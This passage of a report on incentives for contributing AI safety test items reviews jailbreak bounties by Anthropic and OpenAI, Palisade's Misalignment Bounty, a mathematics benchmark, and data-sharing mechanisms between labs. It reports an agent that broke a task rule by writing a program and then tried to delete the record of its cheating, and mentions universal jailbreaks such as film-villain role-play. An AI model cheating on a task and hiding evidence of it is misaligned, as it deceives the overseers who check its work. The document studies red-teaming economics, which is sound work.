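Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. It awarded both prizes and gave a further $25,000 to the other two entrants, for a total of $55,000.

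Entrants in the open contest thus found a universal jailbreak in fewer hours than the invited group had spent without finding one. Anthropic had changed the filters and the questions in the meantime, so this doesn't show that open entry works better. Contest entrants also had an automated grader that quickly showed them whether an answer was good enough, whereas participants in the earlier bounty could, for most of its run, submit a report and then retry it once. Fast feedback speeds up the search, but it also makes it easier to learn which answers the grader accepts.

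### OpenAI's private and public bounties

In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to make GPT-5.5 answer five biosafety questions with a single prompt. OpenAI invited red-teamers from a vetted list and accepted applications from others. It could also give smaller awards for partial success. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. Neither announcement gives the number of participants or awards, so outsiders can't tell whether the original prize attracted too few people or the task was hard.

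Paying only the first finder in full saves money on duplicates, but it can discourage variety. A second universal jailbreak might exploit an unrelated weakness and need a separate fix, but under the April terms its finder would have received only what OpenAI chose to give.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty. It mainly covers AI agents that take harmful actions or leak their users' data, along with leaks of OpenAI's own information and ways around its account controls. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to private campaigns.

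Quinn reported a few days later, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, that the programme had made two awards, averaging $500, against a maximum of $7,500. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 417 finds. Its maximum was $100,000, but its average award over the previous three months was $591. An advertised maximum can therefore be a very poor guide to what a typical finder earns. In November, OpenAI raised the top payout of its bug bounty to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

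*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises OpenAI's safety bounty programme for paying too little and accepting too few reports. When the author checked, the programme had made six awards. The average over the previous three months was $250, which was also the minimum, so every award in those months must have been $250. The author thinks OpenAI's systems were most likely already mostly robust, but also suggests that few people may have known about the programme or that OpenAI may have been keeping payouts down. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The post had received no replies on the forum.

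The post also objects to requiring a failure to occur at least 50 per cent of the time, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. OpenAI's announcement applies this threshold only to attacks that hijack a user's agent, and the post notes that the programme accepts less reliable failures if their impact is high. The objection still matters for a pool, which could catch unreliable failures by running items more often. For example, 59 runs have a 95 per cent chance of showing a failure that occurs 5 per cent of the time. A strict cutoff is also unfair to contributors whose items are close to it, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

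The post also proposes a test environment where newcomers without credentials could show what they can do, perhaps with a language model grading their attempts. This would help a pool find unusual contributors, provided the grader was harder to exploit than Anthropic's.

### Prizes for the best submissions

From 5 August to 9 September 2025, the research group Palisade ran a "Misalignment Bounty" that worked more like a prize contest. Palisade asked for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. Contributors had to send a prompt, a description and a self-contained software environment so that Palisade could repeat the test. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 model attempted each task, an AI judge screened the records, and people then examined the examples.

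Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) report in *Misalignment Bounty* that nine of the 295 submissions won prizes. One received $1,000, three received $500 each and five received $250 each, for a total of $3,750. In the top entry, an agent had to solve a puzzle without writing a program. It wrote one anyway, then tried to delete the file that recorded its cheating.

These submissions come closest in form to test items of all the material described here, because other people can run them. But Palisade wanted to raise public awareness, so its criteria included viral potential and whether a non-expert could grasp the threat. A pool's operator might prefer a failure with little public appeal, such as one in an obscure accounting tool. Contributors could also keep adjusting a task until the agent misbehaved, and Palisade didn't check whether the misbehaviour persisted after small changes to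 the prompt.

Prizes were cheap for Palisade because 97 per cent of submissions earned nothing. The average payout was about $13 per submission, so contributors who spent more than two hours on one could expect less than $7 an hour. Some may have cared more about the cause or the recognition than the money.

### A price for each accepted question

The mathematics test Soohak isn't about safety, but it is an example of paying contributors by the item. Son, Kim and colleagues (*SOOHAK*, 2026) collected the questions in the second half of 2025 for a South Korean government competition between AI developers. They set aside $260,000 for contributors and paid between $36 and $3,623 per accepted question, with a limit of $20,000 per person.

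The price of a question depended on its difficulty category, which the organisers decided by testing the question on a series of AI models. Questions that only small or medium-sized models failed went into an easier set of 702. If the large open models failed too, the question qualified for a harder set, which ended up with 340. The organisers stopped paying for a category once it was full.

Contributors could choose money, authorship of the paper or both. They had to write without AI assistance, sign a confidentiality agreement and give up all rights to accepted questions, so they couldn't reuse or publish them. The organisers banned several people for submitting AI-written questions.

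One small group submitted many of the questions, and a different one earned much of the money. Of the 101 people who submitted questions, 86 had at least one accepted. Among invited contributors, five students submitted 434 questions, mostly for the easier set. Another five people, mostly faculty members, earned a total of $68,000, or 26 per cent of the contributor budget. Paying by difficulty thus gave faculty members a reason to take part even though students could write far more questions. Under a flat rate per question, much of the same budget would have gone to the students.

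An open invitation brought in much less than direct outreach, such as emails to mathematics departments, which recruited 72 of the 86 successful contributors. Among people who found the project by themselves, the three most active sent in 20 questions in total, and the three highest earners made $1,703 together. The organisers also bought 112 of the harder questions in bulk from a separate group, ScienceBench, because individual submissions alone didn't fill that set, even at prices in the thousands of dollars.

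The pay rates influenced what people wrote. In interviews, contributors said that original contest-style problems took a long time to write and were less likely to earn the highest rates, because models could often solve them using more advanced mathematics. Problems built from specialised research papers were a safer way to earn more. Son and colleagues call this an incentive misalignment. A safety pool that paid according to how many models fail an item would probably have the same problem, since contributors would favour items that reliably defeat current models over items that test for more important failures.

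Contributor pay was less than half the project's cost. Its funding of about $550,000 also had to cover review and professional translation. After review, an outside organisation still flagged about 5 per cent of a random sample for possible errors or ambiguity.

The organisers also turned 99 ill-posed questions they had rejected into a test of whether models notice when a question has no proper answer. An operator might likewise keep rejected items that show an unexpected kind of failure, and pay for them if it later uses them.

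### What participants earned

Only Anthropic's first bounty and its open contest report enough to estimate hourly pay.

| Programme | Money | Participation | Average pay | Pay per estimated hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first bounty | $95,000 paid | 183 active people, 4,720 hours | $519 per person | $20 |
| Anthropic's open contest | $55,000 paid | 339 people, 3,700 hours | $162 per person | $15 |
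| Misalignment Bounty | $3,750 paid | 295 submissions | $13 per submission | unknown |
| Soohak | $260,000 budget | 86 people with accepted questions | at most $3,023 per person | unknown |

The hourly figure for the first bounty could be anywhere between $13 and $29 because the working time is uncertain. The figure may be too low, since the estimate of working time relies partly on participants' own reports, and they may have overstated their hours. The open contest's figure of $15 an hour exaggerates the incentive, because entrants knew of only $30,000 in prizes, or about $8 for each hour they worked. Of the 339 entrants, 335 received nothing.

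These averages don't include the time unsuccessful applicants spent, or benefits such as free model access, reputation and the fun of the challenge. They also exclude the organiser's spending on staff, graders, computing and platform fees. An operator that budgeted from them would underestimate its costs and would probably struggle to hire chemists or physicians for $20 an hour with a high risk of earning nothing.

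### Who can use the material

The best-paid safety material here is also the hardest to share. OpenAI's biology bounty puts all prompts, answers and findings under a confidentiality agreement. According to the forum post, Anthropic's current programme pays up to $35,000 and also requires a confidentiality agreement. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues reused about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers to test new filters. Palisade, whose largest prize was $1,000, published its submissions for anyone to use.

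Secrecy makes sense when a successful prompt could help someone build a weapon, but a pool would need the lab's permission to use such material. Soohak is an example of a possible compromise. Its organisers planned to release the questions in late 2026 and offered to test other developers' models on request until then, so developers could benefit without seeing the questions.

### Whether anyone measured diversity

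None of the safety programmes reports a measure of how varied its material was. Sharma and colleagues list many techniques that participants used, but not how many separate weaknesses those techniques exposed. They report that four submissions succeeded on the hardest question and more than 30 on the easiest, which shows how much the questions differed in difficulty but doesn't measure the variety of the attacks.

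Palisade included novelty among its eight criteria but gave it no score. Two of the nine winning entries appear from their titles to involve guessing a number, one with o3 and the other with GPT-5. The submissions are public, so someone could group them by scenario and type of failure to count how many are distinct.

Bounties for universal jailbreaks may even reduce diversity, because they reward a single attack that works on many questions, such as a film-villain role-play that covers fifty subjects.

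Soohak classified its questions by subject, and almost 60 per cent of the 1,141 are in algebra and discrete mathematics, including 269 in number theory. Only one is in mathematical logic. The organisers set quotas by difficulty but didn't pay more for neglected subjects. The imbalance may also reflect who took part, or which subjects suit questions with short answers.

### Why the records can't settle which payment rule works best

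These programmes don't show what the same people would have done under different rules, because the tasks, models and participants all differed and people chose which programmes to join. Palisade's low prizes and Soohak's high ones attracted different people to different work, so we can learn almost nothing about prizes and per-item pay in general by comparing their cost per submission.

Changes within a programme are hard to interpret too. In Anthropic's open contest, every complete success came after the company announced cash prizes. The money may have attracted better testers or made them work harder, but entrants also had several more days by then to learn how the filters behaved.

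The same problem affects Anthropic's later bounties. Between the second and third systems in the table above, the company raised the top reward and paid more for universal attacks, yet the rate of high-risk finds stayed at 8.8 per million queries. The new rewards could still have had an effect, because Anthropic also changed the filters, the access rules and half the questions. For example, if the rewards made testers 50 per cent more productive while the new filters stopped a third of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the rate would have stayed the same.

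Two finds in one round and five in the next are also too few for a reliable comparison. At 8.8 finds per million queries, an experiment would need roughly 2.6 million queries under each payment rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. That is more than Anthropic counted in all four later rounds combined. An operator could learn faster by counting something more common, such as how many questions each person gets answered or how many distinct weaknesses they find.

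The operator would also need to assign payment rules at random, as Rehse, Valet and Walter did in their experiments on paying crowdworkers for novelty. Randomising after people have joined would show how pay affects their work. To learn whether a higher reward attracts different people, the operator would have to randomise the reward offered in the invitations.

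## Getting AI labs to contribute

An operator can run experiments on hundreds of outside testers, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so the operator will probably have to negotiate with each one. Unlike an outside tester, a lab has to test its own models anyway, so it may already have a good test item, and the main disadvantage of contributing it is that other people will see it. But a lab can also use the pool, so an operator can offer it access as well as money.

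### How much disclosure can cost

In the running example, the AI lab (C) can make tests more cheaply than A or B, but its material is worth having only if disclosure costs the lab less than $190.

The operator can leave this decision to C by offering it $410 for three common tests and four rare ones, which is the $220 they cost to make plus $190. C will accept if disclosure costs it less than $190 and refuse otherwise, so the operator doesn't need to know C's exact disclosure cost. The VCG mechanism would pay C the same amount. If disclosure costs C $300, C refuses and the operator buys from A and B.

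The operator can also try to lower C's disclosure cost. If stricter confidentiality halved it to $150, C would accept and the surplus would be $660. That is $40 more than A and B can produce without C, so the stricter rules are worth at most $40. C's tests matter more when fewer people can make them. Without B, the best pool that excludes C has a surplus of $430, so including C raises the surplus at any disclosure cost below $380.

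Some of C's loss may be another lab's gain. Suppose $200 of the $300 is business that C would lose to a rival that learned from its tests, and the rival would gain the same amount. The net loss is then only $100, so a funder who cares about everyone's gains would want C to take part. C would still need at least $520 because it bears the whole $300 loss.

### What a test reveals about its maker

Companies that develop self-driving cars face a similar choice about whether to share crash data. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed twelve people who work with records of crashes and near misses, from twelve organisations, in 2023.

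All twelve interviewees saw benefits in sharing data. One described many companies' cars driving around the San Francisco Bay Area and collecting the same data over and over. The interviewees thought companies could solve the problems of privacy and storage, and the researchers suggest that privacy may partly be an excuse. Companies withheld data mainly because it shows how they work. Finding the dangerous moments in a huge stream of recordings also takes a lot of labour, so people regarded the results as company property. One interviewee's company had 600 to 700 people labelling data.

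Test items carry some of the same risks.

| What crash data can reveal | What a safety test can reveal |
|---|---|
| Which situations the company considers dangerous | Which failures the lab looks for and what it counts as harm |
| Sensors, labels and the design of its models | Little about model design, but sometimes an unreleased feature |
| Where its cars fail | Where its models fail, in a form that attackers can use |
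| Who might be liable for a crash | What the lab knew about a failure, and when |

A prompt probably reveals less about a company's engineering than a crash recording does. But it is easier to reuse, because a prompt that makes one model fail often makes another fail, while a recording depends on one company's sensors. Sharing prompts is therefore more useful to other labs, but a leak would also do more harm.

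The researchers asked interviewees for reasons, not prices, so an operator can't use the study to estimate how much a lab would want to be paid. The sample is also small and Western, and the researchers recruited through their own professional networks, which may have favoured more open people. Still, several interviewees said they would be more willing to share with academics, because this would help their company's reputation and expose less to competitors. Labs might therefore lose less by sharing items with a university or nonprofit that ran a pool and kept the items to itself than by exchanging them directly with rivals.

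Labs also worry about regulators and lawsuits. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will lead to penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage. If sharing a failure also triggers a duty to report it to the government, companies will share less. The forum represents leading labs, so it has an interest in asking for legal protection, but the incentive it describes is real.

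### Antitrust law

Agreements between competitors can draw scrutiny under US antitrust law. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds, such as price fixing, without doing so. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that companies may avoid even lawful safety work if they fear an investigation. Swapping test items looks much less risky than agreeing to delay new models, which a court could see as restricting output.

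There is little official guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, according to the online publication ProMarket. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reported in August that the agencies had still issued no guidance on AI security risks. It says that in-house lawyers can't simply approve direct contact between researchers at different labs, and that slow legal review discourages busy researchers from asking.

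The article's best evidence concerns distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect it and hadn't discussed how to counter it. However, the article was written by people who had already drafted their own legislative proposal and whose institute advised the sponsors of a bill in Congress. The article also acknowledges that rivalry may limit cooperation. If labs are partly using antitrust as an excuse, as car companies may use privacy, a clearer law would help less than the writers hope.

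In July 2026, four members of Congress introduced that bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would give companies a defence against antitrust claims if they exchanged information in good faith and only to address certain AI security risks. The sponsors want it to cover joint testing too. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office lists testing among the work that legal uncertainty discourages.

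The bill covers risks such as weapons development, damage to critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI, so tests for harassment or bad medical advice would generally fall outside it. Companies that receive material would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The bill doesn't protect exchanges of price or cost information, but many payment mechanisms rely on contributors reporting their costs. An operator should therefore collect those reports privately and never pass them from one lab to another. The bill doesn't protect boycotts either, so labs that jointly kept a competitor out of the pool might still have to defend the exclusion in court.

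An independent operator could save labs some legal work by having lawyers approve one standard agreement covering what labs submit, who sees it and how they may use it. Researchers then wouldn't need a new review for every item.

### What labs share now

Labs already have something like a small pool. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* said that all its member companies had signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangerous capabilities, threats from attackers, and weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks. The participating members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and smaller companies are outside the forum.

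The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that members had shared repositories of jailbreaks. It also says that the forum had used its information-sharing agreement to develop evaluation datasets for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve good or harmful purposes. Labs have therefore exchanged sensitive material without a new law and, as far as the forum's accounts show, without paying each other.

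These accounts don't include the figures an operator would need to judge the exchange, such as the number of items, how many each company supplied and how many were near-duplicates. The forum's May brief says that sharing led to concrete safety improvements, but it doesn't name one or estimate how many failures the companies would have found anyway. It warns that vague rules can burden participants with "low-value noise". Outsiders can't tell whether one company is supplying most of the good material while the others send in old jailbreaks.

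The agreement may also be more useful for fixing models than for testing them. It lets companies use what they receive to run evaluations and to generate training data that addresses known safety gaps. Items no longer work as tests once labs have trained on them, so an operator could split incoming items at random, releasing some for training and keeping the rest for tests.

Before this agreement, labs had promised to share information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House since 2023. It turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and used public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored highest.

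Four of the indicators cover whether a company shares information with other companies and with governments, whether it has a forum or mechanism for doing so, and whether that forum shares information on risks. None measures how much a company shares or whether the material is useful. A low score may also mean only that a company published little, because most of the commitments didn't require public reporting. Wang and colleagues criticise the commitments because they didn't require anyone to monitor what companies did.

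OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025, but Felstead notes that they used only publicly released models, possibly because of antitrust concerns. Labs disclose little in this kind of exchange, because they can report the failures they find in a rival's model without handing over their tests. But the number of pairings grows quickly as more labs join. Five labs would need ten pairings to cover everyone, whereas each lab would have to submit its tests to a pool only once.

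Some companies publish test material for anyone to use. In 2022, Anthropic released almost 39,000 red-team attacks along with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Public release helps developers that don't belong to any forum, but it also gives attackers the same material, and future models may be trained on it. Public release therefore suits old or mild failures better than new and dangerous ones.

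### Paying labs with other labs' tests

In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) study what happens when a group rewards contributors only with access. They first prove that when every member gets full access, the group collects only as much data as the member with the lowest cost would have collected alone.

Suppose four labs can each make safety tests for $100 apiece, and having n tests is worth

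$100,000 − $200,000/√n

to each lab. This formula has the same shape as one in the paper. A lab working alone would make 100 tests, because the next one would add less than $100. If the four labs share everything freely, they still make only 100 between them.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose accuracy shaping, in which the benefit that contributors receive depends on how much they supply. The name comes from their setting, where contributors receive a trained model and the operator can make it more or less accurate. With tests, the operator would do the following:

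1. Give a lab nothing for its first 100 tests, since it would have made those anyway.
2. For each further test, release just enough of the other labs' tests to raise the lab's benefit by slightly more than $100.
3. Give the lab the whole pool once its benefit reaches what the whole pool is worth.

A lab that supplied 150 tests would receive about 28 from the others, while one that supplied 235 would receive all of the others' tests, about 704. In equilibrium, the operator's threat to withhold tests is enough to get all four labs to supply about 235 each, so the operator never has to withhold any.

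Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, suggest a simpler rule. If two contributors have collected xᵢ and xⱼ data points, each gives the other

min(xᵢ, xⱼ).

For example, a lab with 60 tests and a lab with 40 would give each other 40. With four equal labs, a lab receives one test from each of the other three for every test it makes, as long as it hasn't made more than they have. It therefore keeps making tests until four more are worth only $100 in total, which happens when each lab has made 63.

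| Arrangement | Tests each lab makes | Tests each lab can use | Payoff of each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs work alone | 100 | 100 | $70,000 |
| Free sharing, with the work split equally | 25 | 100 | $77,500 |
| One-for-one exchange, best equilibrium | 63 | 252 | about $81,100 |
| Accuracy shaping | about 235 | about 939 | about $70,000 |

One-for-one exchange gives these four labs the highest total payoff they could get from any number of tests. But it has other equilibria. If the other three labs make only 25 tests each, the fourth has no reason to make more. Hakim and colleagues solve this by having contributors report their costs and benefits to the mechanism, which calculates the equilibrium that everyone prefers. They prove that honest reporting is best for each contributor, provided the mechanism can enforce the plan.

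Accuracy shaping produces almost four times as many tests, but the labs are no better off than if they had worked alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that labs never gain under this scheme. All the gains from cooperation go into collecting more data, which benefits the people who use the models. A government might like that result, but a lab with any disclosure cost would refuse to join. Under one-for-one exchange, each lab gains about $11,100, so it would join if its disclosure cost were lower than that. Karimireddy and colleagues say accuracy shaping can be adapted to cover fixed costs of joining, but the operator would then have to ask for fewer tests.

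Accuracy shaping can also lead labs to make tests that none would make alone. If each test cost $5,000 in this example, a single lab would make none, and free sharing wouldn't change that. Accuracy shaping could support a pool of about 59 tests. It would still be an equilibrium for every lab to make none, because no lab gains from contributing to an empty pool, but the operator can prevent this by supplying some tests itself.

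Both schemes assume that data points are interchangeable. With real tests, a lab could fill its quota with film-villain prompts and receive another lab's best work in return. An operator would have to measure contributions by what they add to the pool, as the price-curve rule does. Both schemes also assume that contributors don't submit fake data. The basic version of accuracy shaping requires the operator to know each contributor's costs. If the operator doesn't know them, low-cost contributors earn an information rent.

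### When a lab has little to give

Paying labs with access to the pool works only if the operator is willing to withhold tests, which is hard to defend when the tests could prevent harm. Suppose a large lab can make tests for $100 each and a start-up can make them for $800 each. Under one-for-one exchange, the start-up makes about 20 tests and the large lab about 80. They swap 20 each, so the start-up can use 40. It never sees the large lab's other 60 tests, which would be worth about $11,700 to it and would cost nothing to copy.

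Withholding tests from a start-up may harm its customers and the public more than the start-up itself. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compared how much it cost to get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help for less than $300. An attacker can choose the weakest model, so keeping tests from its developer could undo some of the protection that the others provide. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but Google is, so membership alone doesn't guarantee strong safeguards.

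An operator could delay access for labs that contribute little, instead of refusing it. If a test stays useful for two years and these labs have to wait six months, they still get three quarters of its useful life. The incentive to contribute is at most the value of the quarter they miss. A longer delay would strengthen the incentive but leave models exposed for longer, so the operator should release tests for the most serious failures to everyone immediately. It would need a way to rank failures by severity. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed one for jailbreaks, which rates them by the capabilities they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares this method to the standard severity scores for software flaws.

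The operator could also test every lab's models and publish the scores while keeping the test items secret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* already does this with its own benchmarks. It reports results for each model, such as how often attacks get past the model's safeguards against chemical misuse, and keeps the items private so that they don't end up in training data. If a pool did the same, a lab and its customers would at least learn that its model had a problem. Sharing tests might also harm contributors less, because competitors wouldn't see the tests.

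Scores are much less useful than test items for repairing a model, though, because a lab that learns its model fails 6 per cent of attacks doesn't know which ones. The operator could reveal a few examples of each serious weakness and keep the rest to check whether the repair works on similar attacks. The operator would also need access to unreleased models to test them, which some labs may consider more sensitive than sharing prompts.

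Membership conditions are the most promising response, particularly if labs can contribute money instead of tests. Under one-for-one exchange, the start-up in the example has to spend about $16,000 on tests that the large lab could make for about $2,000. The start-up could instead make no tests and pay the large lab $10,000 for access to 100.

| Arrangement | Large lab's payoff | Start-up's payoff |
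|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| One-for-one exchange | about $72,000 | about $52,400 |
| Start-up pays $10,000 for access | $80,000 | $70,000 |

Both do better when the start-up pays the fee. If it can't afford to, a public funder could pay instead, or the operator could base the fee on revenue. The operator could also set other conditions to protect contributors, for instance that members store items securely and fix serious failures before a release. Applying the same published conditions to every lab would also help the operator answer a complaint about a boycott.

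### Requiring labs to share

Governments could instead order labs to contribute, but current rules mostly require companies to report to the authorities. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to conduct adversarial testing and report serious incidents, and California requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither rule requires labs to share their tests with each other, nor does the White House Accord of September 2026, which is voluntary. In August, the White House also announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI, but Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, report that the White House chose not to release it, so outsiders can't check whether it includes a request for labs' tests.

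Requiring labs to share all their tests could leave them with too little reason to make new ones. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a law forced self-driving car companies to pool their data, each company could collect less and rely on the others. If a law made the four equal labs in the earlier example share all their tests, they would make 100 in total, the same as under voluntary free sharing.

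Requiring labs to supply a fixed number of tests has a different weakness, because a lab can comply with the least valuable tests that qualify. Suppose A and B have already supplied the three common and three rare tests in the best plan, and a law requires C to add five. C's cheapest option is to add five more common tests. These would cost $100 to make but, if each is still worth half as much as the one before, would add only about $39 of value to the pool. C could also submit tests for failures that its own models no longer have, or that mainly embarrass competitors.

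Car companies have behaved similarly. Sandhaus and colleagues report that these companies rarely share more than the law requires, and the required crash reports often contain only general facts such as the month, the manufacturer and whether anyone was hurt. A regulator could write a more detailed rule for test items, but it would still have to judge whether a lab had held back its best ones, which the pool's operator can't detect from the submissions alone. Auditors with access to a lab's internal test records could help by checking whether the failures that led the lab to change its models also appear among its submissions.

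A law could also combine a duty to contribute with payment. The operator could pay C the $220 its tests cost to make, rather than $410, and the government could charge C $190 if it stayed out. Under either arrangement, C would contribute only if disclosure cost it less than $190. The operator would spend less, and if C stayed out, the charge could help pay A and B. But the government would need to know what C's tests were worth and what A and B could supply instead. It would also have to require three common and four rare tests of real value, or C could avoid the charge by submitting seven tests of little value.
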